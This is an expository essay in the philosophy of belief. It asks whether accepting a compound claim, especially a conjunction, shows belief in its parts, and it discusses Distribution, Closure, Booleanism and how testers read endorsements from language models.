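# What accepting a compound claim shows about belief in its parts, in people and in language models

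## What is inferred when we pass from a compound claim to its parts?

A compound claim is built from simpler claims with a connective such as "and", "or", "if" or "because". When someone accepts a compound claim, listeners routinely treat this as evidence of what that person believes about its parts. How sound this inference is depends partly on logic and partly on what belief is. The question also matters to people who test language models (the kind of program behind a chatbot), because they often ask compound questions and must then decide what the answers show.

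Suppose Ann says yes to "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running", and Ben says yes to "If the bridge is closed, the ferry is running". Ann seems to have revealed her opinion about the bridge, but Ben has not, because he may think the bridge is open, or have no idea, and know only that the ferry company runs a boat whenever the bridge shuts. The inference to Ann's opinion must have something to do with "and", since both sentences contain the words "the bridge is closed" and only hers seems to justify it.

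### The connectives

A conjunction, "A and B", is true when both of its parts, called conjuncts, are true. "A because B" is true only when both parts are true and B explains A. In a conditional, "if A, then B", A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. In textbook logic, a conditional is false only when A is true and B is false. Philosophers dispute whether the everyday "if" works that way, but either way a person can reasonably accept a conditional while rejecting both of its parts.

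A disjunction, "A or B", is true in three of the four possible cases, as the truth table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out: when both parts are true, when only A is, and when only B is. That is enough to show why accepting a disjunction points to neither disjunct:

- "A or B" is true when A is true and B is false, so accepting it leaves B open.
- "A or B" is true when B is true and A is false, so accepting it leaves A open.

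The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nicholas, who is in Paris or Toulouse. Someone who learns this can conclude that he is in France, but not which city he is in. They could be certain of the disjunction and still think the two cities equally likely. Confidence in a disjunction guarantees only that at least one disjunct gets at least half as much confidence, because the probability of "A or B" is never more than the sum of the probabilities of A and B.

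### Four relations between a whole and its part

One claim entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false. Ann's sentence entails that the bridge is closed. This is a fact about the two claims, so it would hold even if nobody had ever thought of them. People also have other relations in mind when they move from Ann's sentence to the claim about the bridge. Those relations are facts about believers and speakers, and entailment does not guarantee any of them.

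Joint acceptance is a matter of what people say. In a minimal sense that applies to both people and machines, accepting a sentence means saying yes to it, whether or not the yes expresses a belief. Suppose a passenger on the pier fills in a questionnaire. He can see the ferry moving, so he ticks "yes" beside Ann's sentence without thinking much about its first half. On the next page he reaches "The bridge is closed" by itself and ticks "don't know". He has accepted Ann's sentence but not its first half, even though the sentence entails it.

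Inclusion concerns whether believing a compound claim brings with it believing its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes an imaginary organism with two separate detectors. One has the function of putting the organism in state alpha when P is true, and the other has the function of putting it in state beta when P and Q are both true. Neither state is a component of the other, and they have nothing important in common except what they represent. The organism could therefore be in beta without being in alpha, for example if the P detector broke. If believing is just being in such states for this organism, it would then believe "P and Q" without believing P. The example is meant as a contrast with humans, since most people who think beliefs are representations think that human beliefs have shared parts. But their view is a claim about minds, and it doesn't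 follow from the fact that "P and Q" entails P.

Commitment is an obligation to accept the part or give up the whole. A compound claim can entail a part without creating this obligation, but examples are contrived. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, it could not have been false, and so every claim entails it, including "The bridge is closed or Goldbach's conjecture is true". If a woman accepts that sentence only because she has seen the barrier across the road, her acceptance doesn't oblige her to believe anything about prime numbers. The obligation is much harder to deny for an ordinary conjunction. Ann can hardly keep her sentence and refuse its first half without being at fault.

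Inclusion and commitment are the easiest pair to confuse, because "she's committed to it" can sound like a report of what somebody thinks. Smart, in *Disbelief Is a Distinct Doxastic Attitude*, considers a person who believes p and also believes "if p, then q". That person is rationally committed to q, but real people in that position sometimes reject q. Smart comments that "we should not derive an is from an ought".

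### What it takes to believe something

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case, with no suggestion of faith or doubt. The thing believed is a proposition, which a sentence and its translations both express. A person can still believe something while not thinking about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man called Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. His belief is occurrent when he is thinking it and dispositional the rest of the time.

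Philosophers disagree about what this state consists in, and their answers change what we have to look for in Ann. Many, most famously Jerry Fodor, take a belief to be a stored mental representation that is available for inference and planning. They half-jokingly say that the representation is in the believer's "belief box". On this view, the question is whether Ann's box contains an entry for the bridge or only one for the conjunction. The conjunction has a component about the bridge, but that doesn't settle the question, because Ben's conditional has the same component and he may well think the bridge is open.

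A smaller group thinks stored representations are more like maps than sentences. A map that shows the bridge closed and the ferry running already shows the bridge closed, so there is no separate entry for the bridge to look for. But a single map has trouble representing inconsistent opinions, which people certainly have.

Dispositionalists care less about what is inside the believer's head. For them, believing that the bridge is closed is being disposed to say so when asked, to be surprised at the sight of cars crossing, and to plan another route. More liberal dispositionalists also count private reactions, so on their view a Muscovite who silently condemned Stalin's purges in 1937 still believed they were wrong. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett locate belief in a pattern that an observer can make sense of. If Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, the simplest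 way to make sense of her behavior is to say she believes a hurricane may be coming. On either approach, a good way to test whether Ann believes the bridge is closed is to see whether she sets off towards it.

Those who think of belief as storage can say that a person who has stored only "A and B" explicitly believes the conjunction and implicitly believes A. On one proposal, a person implicitly believes whatever she can swiftly derive from what she explicitly believes. Someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets implicitly believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, without a separate record for each. Few derivations are swifter than the one from "A and B" to A. But swiftness comes in degrees, so the proposal gives no sharp line between what a person implicitly believes and what she could merely work out.

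The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that most readers had never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet would have agreed at once that he was not. They may have believed this already, or come to believe it only when asked. Smart insists on distinguishing a belief someone already has from a readiness to form one. In practice, a direct question gets the same answer in both cases. If Ann is asked about the bridge and says that it is closed, she may have believed so all along or formed the belief in the second before she replied.

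So far we have treated belief as all or nothing. Credence is degree of confidence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The standard way to interpret the number is through betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it isn't.

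Lotteries are a problem for the view that belief is just high credence. A ticket holder may have a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose and still regard the matter as open, while she flatly believes, with somewhat less confidence, that her son is at school. If that description is right, we can't tell whether a person believes a claim from her credence alone.

### From saying yes to believing

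According to the principle of disquotation, anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* traces the principle to Saul Kripke's work of 1979. It does not apply to a liar, who is not sincere, to the passenger on the pier, who was not reflective, or to a person who misunderstands the words, who is not competent.

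The converse principle is that anyone who denies a sentence, or withholds acceptance from it, in the same sincere, reflective and competent way does not believe what it expresses. Lois Lane accepts "Superman is strong" and denies "Clark Kent is strong", not knowing that they are the same man. By disquotation, she believes that Superman is strong, but by the converse principle she does not believe that Clark Kent is.

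Suppose someone sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts "A and B" but, just as carefully, withholds acceptance from A. By disquotation she believes the conjunction, and by the converse principle she does not believe A. She would then be a counterexample to Distribution, the principle that, necessarily, whoever believes a conjunction believes each conjunct. A defender of Distribution therefore has to give up either disquotation or its converse, or argue that no such person is possible, perhaps because anyone who answered like that would have shown that she did not understand "and".

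### Three views of the step

We can distinguish three positions on the step from whole to part, using labels of convenience rather than established terms. On the ipso facto view, believing a conjunction is believing each conjunct, with no further step. On the compositional view, a person's attitude to a compound is built from her attitudes to its parts, in a way the connective determines. On the inferential view, a person can believe a compound as a unit, and she comes to believe its parts only by a further inference, however small.

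The closest thing to a source for the first label is what Smart calls the Ipso Facto Attitude Thesis, which is much broader. According to this thesis, anyone who has an attitude such as belief towards a complex proposition of any kind has one towards each of its constituents. Smart distinguishes two readings, on which the attitude to the part is either identical to the attitude to the whole or a distinct attitude that accompanies it. He grants that the thesis is intuitive for conjunctions but shows that it does badly for other complex propositions.

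Suppose someone believes an expert who tells her "if p, then not q". She also believes p, but has never considered "not q" by itself. If her belief in a claim extends to its constituents, she believes "not q", which seems reasonable enough. But q is a constituent of "not q", so by the same reasoning she believes q. If she instead has a separate attitude to "not q", we can't tell from the thesis which attitude it is.

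So anyone who wants the ipso facto view for "and" needs a reason specific to "and". The compositional view allows for such a reason because it lets each connective have its own rule. For example, believing "A and B" might consist in believing A and believing B, while believing "not A" might consist in rejecting A. The inferential view needs no special rule for "and", but it has to explain why it seems so strange when someone fails to draw such an easy inference.

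### How a language model endorses a claim

Testers commonly get an endorsement from a language model in one of three ways. The simplest is to ask whether a claim is true and read the yes-or-no answer. The other two produce a number and are easy to confuse with each other.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A tester can ask "Is the bridge closed?", request a one-word reply, and look up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", called first-token probabilities, before any reply appears. Testers often rescale these so that the two add up to 1. If "Yes" gets 0.6, "No" gets 0.2, and other openings get the remaining 0.2, the rescaled probability of "Yes" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the model writes out some reasoning before it answers, the first token of the reply is no longer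 the answer, so the tester has to look up the probabilities at the point where the answer comes.

Alternatively, we can ask the model how likely it is that the bridge is closed and take the figure it writes, such as "75%". This stated probability is part of the model's output, like any other sentence, whereas the first-token probability measures the process that produces the output.

The probability a model gives to "Yes" when asked whether a claim is true can differ from the probability it states for that claim, and the difference need not be a mistake. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely and has to answer yes or no will say yes nearly every time. Similarly, a model might put 0.99 on "Yes" and still write "70%" when asked for a probability. The 0.99 is the probability of a word, and treating it as a credence in the claim requires a further assumption about how the model's answers relate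 to its confidence. A tester who compares the first-token probability of "Yes" for "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running" with the stated probability for "The bridge is closed" is therefore comparing two different quantities, and a mismatch would not by itself show that the model is inconsistent about the bridge.

Saying that a model accepts a claim means only that the model endorses it on one of these readouts. The theories of belief already described differ on whether anything in the model counts as a belief. Disquotation can't settle this, because it applies only to speakers who are sincere, reflective and competent, and whether a model can be sincere is part of the dispute.

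## Is believing a conjunction already believing its conjuncts?

We can write Distribution as a formula:

B(A and B) → (B(A) and B(B))

B(A) means that a particular person believes A, and the arrow means "if the left side holds, the right side holds too". Defenders of Distribution think it is necessarily true, for every possible believer and every pair of claims. A single possible exception would therefore refute it, even if everyone alive believed the conjuncts of every conjunction they believed.

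Philosophers use Distribution as a premise more often than they argue for it. Scott Soames (1987), Timothy Williamson (2000) and Jeff Speaks (2006), for example, assume either it or the matching principle for knowledge. The assumption is natural, since "Ann thinks the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, but does she think the bridge is closed?" sounds like a joke. In Smart's example, someone who knows nothing about a subject hears an authority endorse "p and q" and believes it, but never thinks about p or q individually. It still seems right to say that she believes p and believes q.

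Kowalewska (2024), in *Reasoning without the conjunction closure*, reports a broader intuition that believing a conjunction is equivalent to believing all its conjuncts. This equivalence combines Distribution with its converse, that whoever believes each conjunct believes the conjunction. Kowalewska goes on to argue against the assumption that a rational person is always justified in believing the conjunction of her beliefs. So someone can find the equivalence intuitive and still doubt the converse, which suggests that we shouldn't accept Distribution on intuition alone.

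Simon Evnine claims that, in normal circumstances, believing a conjunction is just believing its conjuncts (abstract of *Believing Conjunctions*, 1999, in PhilArchive's *Results for 'conjunction of beliefs'*). Unlike Distribution, this claim leaves room for exceptions in abnormal circumstances.

### Moore's paradox

One reason to accept Distribution is that it helps explain a puzzle the philosopher G. E. Moore raised about sentences such as "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining". The sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without people realizing it, and somebody else could say the same thing about me without absurdity. But there seems to be something badly wrong with believing it about myself.

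Suppose Carla believes it. By Distribution, she has two further beliefs:

1. She believes that it is raining.
2. She believes that she does not believe that it is raining.

Since she has the first belief, the second is false, and so the conjunction is false whatever the weather. Moore's sentence can be true, and Carla can believe it, but it can't be true while she believes it.

The explanation depends on Distribution. Otherwise, Carla might believe the whole sentence without believing that it is raining. If it were raining, both halves would then be true, and her belief would be correct.

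Distribution does not show that Carla's state of mind is impossible, because "It is raining" and "I do not believe that it is raining" are consistent, and people make mistakes about their own beliefs. To conclude that Carla is irrational, we also need the premise that a rational person avoids beliefs she could see to be false just by noticing that she holds them. The explanation also doesn't apply as well to the variant "It is raining and I believe that it is not raining". Here Distribution implies that Carla believes it is raining and believes that she believes it is not raining. Both halves of the variant could be true if she has contradictory beliefs about the weather.

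Moore's paradox therefore gives Distribution some support, but a weaker principle might explain the paradox nearly as well. Suppose people who believe a conjunction nearly always come to believe its conjuncts as soon as they consider them. Then anyone who reflected on Moore's sentence would end up in Carla's position, and the sentence would seem just as strange. To show that the connection is necessary, a defender of Distribution has to derive the principle from an account of what belief is or what a conjunction is.

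### Belief as a set of possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) is the best-known defence of an account on which the derivation takes one line. A possible world is a complete way things could be. On this account, a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, and a person's belief state is the set D of worlds that, as far as she believes, might be the actual one. She believes A when A is true in every world in D, that is, when D is a subset of A.

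If we ignore everything except the bridge and the ferry, there are four worlds: closed and running, closed and idle, open and running, open and idle. "The bridge is closed" is the set containing the first two. "The ferry is running" contains the first and the third. Their conjunction is the overlap of the two sets, which contains only the world where the bridge is closed and the ferry is running. Ann believes the conjunction, so her D contains no other world. It therefore contains no world where the bridge is open, which is what it takes, on this account, for her to believe that the bridge is closed. In general:

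- D is a subset of the overlap of A and B.
- The overlap of A and B is a subset of A, and also of B.
- So D is a subset of A, and also of B.

The account also gives the right result for Ben, who accepted only "If the bridge is closed, the ferry is running". On the textbook reading of "if", his sentence rules out only the world where the bridge is closed and the ferry is idle. His D can contain the other three worlds, and the bridge is open in two of them, so he need not believe that it is closed.

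On this view, Ann ipso facto believes each conjunct when she believes the conjunction. She doesn't have to infer it, because a belief state that lies inside the conjunction's smaller set also lies inside each conjunct's larger set. This remains true if we divide her mind into several belief states and count her as believing whatever she believes in any of them, since any state that lies inside the conjunction also lies inside each conjunct.

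The trouble is that the derivation of Distribution also gives us Closure, the principle that people believe everything their beliefs entail. The derivation uses only the fact that the conjunct is true in every world where the conjunction is true, and the same holds for anything else the conjunction entails. Stalnaker himself discussed the case of William III, who believed in 1700 that England could avoid war with France. That entails that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but it seems wrong to say that William believed anything about nuclear war.

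Soames used Distribution to argue from this difficulty against identifying propositions with sets of worlds or similar circumstances. Suppose that A entails C. Then "A and C" is true in the same worlds as A, so if propositions are sets of worlds, they are the same proposition. Anyone who believes A therefore believes "A and C", and by Distribution she believes C. Closure clashes with the limits of real reasoners, but anyone who rejects it and keeps Distribution must say that A and "A and C" can be different propositions even when they are true in the same worlds.

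### Conjuncts as parts of the content

We want a relation that holds between a conjunction and its conjuncts but not between a claim and everything it entails. Stephen Yablo's work on subject matter suggests one. Suppose you know that you locked the front door. It follows that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, but you don't seem to know that, since a report of an open door might well make you reconsider. Yablo's explanation is that the conclusion changes the subject from the door to what evidence there might be elsewhere.

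Moving from "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running" to "The bridge is closed" doesn't change the subject in this way, because the conjunction was already partly about the bridge. Moving from "The bridge is closed" to "The bridge is closed or babirusas are mammals" does change it, because babirusas (wild pigs from Indonesia) are a new subject. So if belief carries over only to claims that follow from what a person already believes and add no new subject matter, Ann believes the conjuncts, and we need not credit her with any opinion about babirusas.

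Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics is one way to make the idea precise. Instead of whole worlds, it starts with states, such as the bridge's being closed, which can be parts of larger states. A state exactly verifies a claim when it makes the claim true and every part of it is relevant to doing so. The clause for conjunction is this:

A state exactly verifies "A and B" when it is the fusion of a state that exactly verifies A and a state that exactly verifies B.

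The fusion of two states is the smallest state that has both of them as parts. Let c be the state of the bridge being closed, f the state of the ferry running, and c+f their fusion. Then c+f exactly verifies Ann's conjunction. But only c exactly verifies "The bridge is closed". The fusion doesn't, because the ferry running has nothing to do with whether the bridge is closed.

The subset argument doesn't work with exact verifiers, because the set of exact verifiers for the conjunction is {c+f}, the set for the conjunct is {c}, and neither is a subset of the other. If believing a claim meant that every state in one's belief state exactly verified it, Ann could believe the conjunction without believing that the bridge was closed. So we have to secure Distribution separately, by choosing a different relation between what a person believes overall and each thing she believes.

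The relation that does the job is conjunctive parthood. P is a conjunctive part of Q when two conditions hold:

- Every verifier of P is part of some verifier of Q.
- Every verifier of Q has some verifier of P as a part.

"The bridge is closed" meets both conditions with respect to Ann's conjunction, because c is part of c+f. "The bridge is closed or babirusas are mammals" fails the first condition, because one of its verifiers is the state of babirusas' being mammals, which isn't part of c+f. If we treat everything a person believes as one large proposition, and say that she believes A when A is a conjunctive part of it, then belief distributes over conjunction. A conjunct is part of the conjunction, so it is also part of any larger proposition that the conjunction is part of.

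Like the possible-worlds account, this is an ipso facto view. It has the advantage of allowing Distribution without Closure, but that advantage is less secure than it looks. Ann can surely see that either babirusas are mammals or they aren't, even if she has no idea what a babirusa is. Once she believes this, states about babirusas become parts of her overall belief state, so the babirusa disjunction meets both conditions and she counts as believing it. Defenders can reply that different states of Ann make it true that she believes different things, so we need not combine them all into one state whose subject matter includes everything. That reply may work, but it makes the theory more complicated, and Distribution holds with or without it.

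Grasping a whole also may not guarantee grasping its parts. A creature that can't detect anything smaller than an elephant might be very good at recognising pink elephants but very bad at recognising pink things, since most of them are smaller. We could say it has the concept of a pink elephant but not the concept of pink. Someone who thinks grasping the whole does guarantee grasping the parts can answer that we should judge the creature's grasp of "pink" only by the things it can detect, and by that standard it does fine.

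More important, the structure of the contents does not force us to define belief by conjunctive parthood. Someone who doubts Distribution could accept everything about verifiers and fusions and still choose a different condition for belief. The account therefore shows how Distribution could hold without Closure, but it gives a sceptic little reason to think that Distribution does hold.

### A conjunction as nothing more than its conjuncts

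Rubenstein (2025), in *Conjunction as Identity*, develops the more radical idea that a conjunction is its conjuncts. On this view, the proposition that snow is white and grass is green is the two propositions that snow is white and that grass is green, not a third proposition, much as "Whitehead and Russell" stands for two people.

One reason to think that a conjunction is just its conjuncts is that it seems to add nothing to them. Any propositions, however unrelated, have exactly one conjunction. Someone listing all the truths would repeat herself if she included both the conjuncts and their conjunction. If the conjunction is the conjuncts, none of this needs further explanation.

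Rubenstein also offers an argument modelled on one that Frank Ramsey gave about negation in 1927. Ramsey imagined a language in which people negate a sentence by writing it upside down. Doing this twice gives back the original sentence, which suggests that a double negation is the same proposition as the one we started with. In Rubenstein's version, people write sentences on top of one another instead of one after another. They can then treat the pile as a single sentence and, for example, put "not" in front of it. Call what they express by piling up sentences "combination". The argument runs:

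1. Combining two propositions gives just those two propositions.
2. Combination is conjunction.
3. So conjoining two propositions gives just those two propositions.

The first premise is supposed to be true because of how we set up the language. In support of the second, Rubenstein points out that English has a practical reason to write conjunctions differently from lists of sentences, because piles of sentences quickly become illegible. Anyone who rejects the second premise also has to say that "not" in front of a pile means something different from "not (A and B)", and that English cannot express that meaning.

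A critic might reply that the stipulation fails because, once we can put "not" in front of the pile, it may have become one sentence expressing one proposition. The first premise would then need an argument. Rubenstein concedes that stipulations about imaginary languages can fail, but thinks this reply assumes what is in dispute, that no single sentence can express what several sentences express.

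Disjunction causes more trouble for the view that a conjunction is its conjuncts. Any propositions also have exactly one disjunction, and it too seems to add nothing to them, so we could equally say that a disjunction is its disjuncts. We can't say both, since "A and B" and "A or B" are different claims. A defender can reply that a conjunction is true when its conjuncts are, whereas a disjunction can be true when its disjuncts, taken together, are not, but only by assuming that several propositions taken together are true only when every one of them is. If we counted them as true when at least one is, the disjunction would fit and the conjunction would not. Rubenstein concludes that a defender of the view has to give priority to "every", and admits that this looks arbitrary. The imagined language has the same problem, because a reader who finds two sentences in a pile can't tell from the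 pile alone whether the writer means both or at least one.

Rubenstein doesn't claim that the identity explains Distribution, and the belief cases in the paper concern the opposite direction, in which a person believes the conjuncts but not the conjunction. Still, it is tempting to reason that if the conjunction is the conjuncts, then Ann believes the conjuncts in believing the conjunction, with no step in between.

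This inference has a gap, because believing some propositions together may not be the same as believing each of them. Whitehead and Russell wrote *Principia Mathematica*, but it doesn't follow that Whitehead wrote it and that Russell wrote it. Rubenstein uses a similar distinction to deal with lotteries, where a person may believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing all of those propositions collectively. Distribution needs the reverse principle, that whoever believes some propositions collectively believes each one. That is very plausible, but it doesn't follow from the identity of a conjunction with its conjuncts. If disjunctions were likewise their disjuncts, someone who believes that Nicholas is in Paris or Toulouse would stand in the belief relation to those two propositions, but she need not believe either of them. So Distribution has to be explained by the particular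 way in which someone who believes a conjunction believes its conjuncts together.

A second gap is that the identity is meant to hold between states of affairs, which are aspects of the world, rather than between ways of thinking about them. As Lois Lane's two attitudes towards Superman showed, someone's attitude to a proposition can depend on the guise, the sentence or other representation under which they grasp it. Even if the conjunction and the conjuncts are the same states of affairs, Ann might believe them under the guise of one long sentence but not under the guises of two short ones. Whether that would count as a failure of Distribution depends on whether belief is a relation to states of affairs alone or to states of affairs under a guise.

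If we fill both gaps, we get the purest form of the ipso facto view, on which Ann has no separate attitude to the bridge for us to explain. This form is incompatible with the possible-worlds account. On that account, "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge is closed, and either it is raining or it isn't" are the same proposition because they are true in the same worlds, but on Rubenstein's view they differ because the second is more than one proposition.

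### Stored sentences and the step to the part

Suppose instead that Fodor is right about the belief box, and that it holds sentence-like items. Ann reads a notice and puts "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running" in her belief box as a single item. That doesn't by itself add "The bridge is closed" as a separate item. Some process in her has to take the long sentence as input and produce the short one. That step may be tiny and unconscious, but it makes this an inferential view.

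The short sentence's presence inside the long one doesn't show that Ann believes it, since Ben's conditional contains it too. Smart is sympathetic to the idea that whoever entertains a complex proposition, in the sense of being in a position to have an attitude to it, also entertains its constituents. But as he describes the position, it would then be up to the person which attitude to take towards each constituent. This would mean that Ann and Ben both entertain the constituent they share, but not that Ann believes it.

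A better reply appeals to what it is to understand "and". Imagine someone who stored sentences whose halves were joined by a certain symbol, but had no tendency to infer either half from the whole. We would have no reason to translate the symbol as "and" rather than "or". So perhaps a disposition to make that inference is part of understanding "and", so that nobody can believe a conjunction as a conjunction without it.

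This seems right, but being disposed to form a belief is not obviously the same as having it. If implicit belief counts, the disposition is enough, and Ann believes that the bridge is closed before she infers it. If only stored items count as beliefs, the disposition guarantees only that she will normally come to believe it. Dispositions can also fail to take effect. A fragile glass packed in foam does not break when someone drops it, and a person who understands "and" might fall asleep between reading the notice and drawing the conclusion.

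The reply may also prove too much. Someone who understands "and" is disposed to infer "A and B" from the separate premises A and B, as well as to infer each of them from "A and B". If having the disposition were enough for having the belief, anyone who believed both conjuncts would already believe the conjunction, and this is the half of the equivalence that lotteries make doubtful. A defender of Distribution can respond that forming a conjunction requires bringing together two beliefs that may never come to mind at the same time, while taking one apart requires only the belief the person already has. This makes it much harder for the step from whole to part to go wrong, though not clearly impossible.

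So someone who thinks beliefs are stored sentences can accept something close to Distribution by using a broad definition of belief. A dispositionalist is even closer to Distribution, because she thinks Ann's readiness to act on the conjunct is most of what it takes to believe it.

### What is left for the compositional view

None of these accounts requires the compositional view that a person's attitude to a compound is built from her attitudes to its parts. "Compositional" usually describes meaning, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The meaning of Ben's conditional is built from the meanings of its parts, but it doesn't follow that his belief in the conditional is built from beliefs about the bridge and the ferry.

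Evnine's suggestion comes closest, since it makes belief in a conjunction consist in belief in the conjuncts, at least normally. Distribution follows immediately from this rule for "and". But there can't be a similar rule for "or". Suppose two of Nicholas's friends have no opinion on whether he is in Paris, and no opinion on whether he is in Toulouse. One knows that he is in one of the two cities, and the other has no idea where he is. They have the same attitudes to the disjuncts, but only the first believes the disjunction, so attitudes to the disjuncts alone don't determine whether someone believes the disjunction.

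The rule for "and" is also hard to combine with a tempting rule for "not", that believing "not A" consists in rejecting A. Dialetheists, philosophers who hold that some contradictions are true, say they believe certain claims of the form "p and not p". By the rule for "and", a dialetheist who believes such a claim believes both p and "not p". By the rule for "not", she therefore both accepts and rejects p, which, as Smart points out, even dialetheists do not think possible. One could add an exception for conjuncts the believer knows to be contradictory, but Smart finds this ad hoc and suggests that people who hold the rule for "not" would do better to give up ipso facto attitudes altogether. Giving up only the rule for "not" is a smaller change. The dialetheist then believes both p and "not p", as Distribution requires, and we don't have to say that she rejects anything she accepts.

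## Can someone believe a conjunction without believing both conjuncts?

Geoffrey Hall thinks someone can believe a conjunction without believing both conjuncts. His paper *Booleanism and Belief*, which is not on his list of publications, addresses much the same difficulty that led Soames to deny that propositions are sets of worlds. Hall keeps a fairly coarse view of propositions and instead gives up Distribution, the principle that anyone who believes a conjunction believes each conjunct.

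### Booleanism and the conflation argument

Booleanism, which takes its name from the logician George Boole, is the view that logically equivalent sentences of propositional logic express the same proposition. Propositional logic deals with "and", "or", "not" and the textbook "if", and two of its sentences are logically equivalent when they have the same truth value in every row of a truth table. So "A and B" expresses the same proposition as "B and A", and "not not A" expresses the same one as A. This is easy to accept, but Booleanism also says that these two sentences express the same proposition:

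- The bridge is closed.
- The bridge is closed, and either the bridge is closed or babirusas are mammals.

Booleanism is weaker than Stalnaker's account. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it is true in every possible world, so for Stalnaker it is the same proposition as "2 + 2 = 4". A truth table doesn't make the two equivalent, so a Booleanist can say that they are different propositions. But Booleanism is still strong enough for what we can call the conflation argument:

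1. Suppose that A entails B.
2. Then A and "A and B" are logically equivalent. If A is true, B is true as well, and so is the conjunction. If A is false, the conjunction is false.
3. By Booleanism, A and "A and B" are the same proposition.
4. So anyone who believes A believes "A and B".
5. By Distribution, anyone who believes "A and B" believes B.
6. So anyone who believes A believes B.

The conclusion is Closure, at least for entailments in propositional logic. Closure also implies Distribution, because "A and B" entails both A and B. A Booleanist must therefore accept both principles or reject both, even though Distribution seems obvious and Closure seems absurd. Booleanists can't treat conjunctions as a special kind of proposition, because on their view every proposition is the conjunction of itself with anything it entails. So a principle about belief in conjunctions applies to every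 belief.

Closure causes trouble even if we restrict it to propositional logic. We can write the rules and clues of a Sudoku puzzle in propositional logic, using 729 simple sentences, one for each digit in each cell of the nine-by-nine grid. In a proper puzzle, the rules and clues together entail the digit in every empty cell. Suppose Elsa trusts her puzzle book and believes one long conjunction that states all the rules and clues, which entail that there is a 7 in the top right cell. By Closure, she already believes that there is a 7 in that cell, even though she hasn't started solving the puzzle.

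### Three ways out

Soames avoids the conclusion by rejecting Booleanism, and with it step 3. He thinks propositions are structured like sentences. "A and B" contains B as a constituent, while A may not contain it, so they are different propositions even when A entails B. He can then keep Distribution without Closure, although the structure alone doesn't explain why Distribution should hold. The drawback is that "A and B" and "B and A" also become different propositions.

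*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) draws on theories that explain some failures of closure by making belief depend on a topic or on what the believer is inquiring into. Like Yablo's account of subject matter, these theories can avoid attributing beliefs about babirusas to Ann. They help less with Elsa's case, because the solution to her puzzle is about the same cells and digits as the rules and clues. If only new subject matter can block an entailment, she still counts as believing the solution.

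Stalnaker accepts Closure and tries to explain away the cases where it seems false. He could say that Elsa believes the solution but doesn't know which completed grid expresses it, and that she learns how the symbols represent the world by solving the puzzle. This explanation is fairly natural for someone who can't follow a sentence with several negations, but Elsa understands "There is a 7 in the top right cell."

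Hall rejects Distribution, so he blocks the argument at step 5. Elsa believes a proposition that is, among other things, a conjunction. One of its conjuncts is "There is a 7 in the top right cell", which she doesn't believe.

Another option is to deny step 4, which relies on Leibniz's Law, the principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. *Intuition and the Substitution Argument* describes Russellianism, the view that verbs like "believes" relate a thinker to whatever the "that" clause stands for. If the truth of a belief report also depends on the words in the clause, two reports can differ in truth value even though their clauses express the same proposition. We could then say that Elsa believes that A but doesn't believe that A and B, without denying that A is the same proposition as "A and B". But then belief reports don't describe a simple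 relation between a person and a proposition, and we need to decide what Distribution is a principle about.

To choose between these options, it would help to have independent evidence about Distribution. Hall offers five arguments against it.

### A connective learned from logicians

In one of Hall's cases, some logicians use the word "plock" to join sentences, and "A plock B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. Dora has heard them talk and knows that "plock" joins sentences, but she has never seen its truth table. A logician she trusts tells her "The bridge is closed plock the ferry is running", and she accepts it. When someone then asks her whether the bridge is closed, she says she doesn't know, because for all she can tell "plock" means "or".

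Disquotation implies that Dora believes that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, since that is what the "plock" sentence expresses. But the converse principle implies that she doesn't believe that the bridge is closed.

The case assumes that Dora's word can mean what the experts mean by it even though she couldn't explain it herself. An example from Tyler Burge in 1979 makes this assumption more plausible. A patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis only affects joints, so he doesn't fully understand the word, but we would still say that he has a false belief about arthritis.

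The best reply is that Dora believes only that a certain sentence is true. If I don't speak Hungarian and a reliable friend assures me that some Hungarian sentence is true, I don't come to believe what the sentence expresses. Dora understands more than I do in that case, since she understands the two sentences that "plock" connects, but she lacks the information that would distinguish believing both of them from believing that at least one of them is true. The patient, by contrast, knows a good deal about arthritis. I would not give up Distribution because of Dora's case alone, and the remaining cases are meant to avoid this difficulty.

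### Denying a conditional on Twin Earth

The textbook conditional "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so its denial is logically equivalent to "A and not B". But people often deny a conditional without accepting A. Someone might deny "If the bridge is closed, the ferry has sunk" because closing a bridge doesn't sink ferries, and have no idea whether the bridge is closed.

This doesn't refute Distribution, because the everyday "if" may not be the textbook one. Hall's speaker therefore lives on a Twin Earth where "if" expresses the textbook conditional, which philosophers call the material conditional. The original Twin Earth, which Hilary Putnam introduced in 1973, is a planet just like ours except that the stuff its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical composition. Their word refers to a different liquid, although they could be exactly like us internally.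 Hall's speaker denies "If the bridge is closed, the ferry has sunk" for the reason just given. Disquotation implies that he believes the negated conditional, which, according to Booleanism, is the proposition that the bridge is closed and the ferry has not sunk. Yet he doesn't accept "The bridge is closed".

A defender of Distribution can ask what makes the Twin Earth speaker's "if" a material conditional. If everyone on Twin Earth denies conditionals as freely as we do, we seem to have little reason to interpret their "if" by the truth table. If the others follow the truth table and he is the exception, the interpretation is easier to defend, but then he has misunderstood a common word and his case starts to resemble Dora's.

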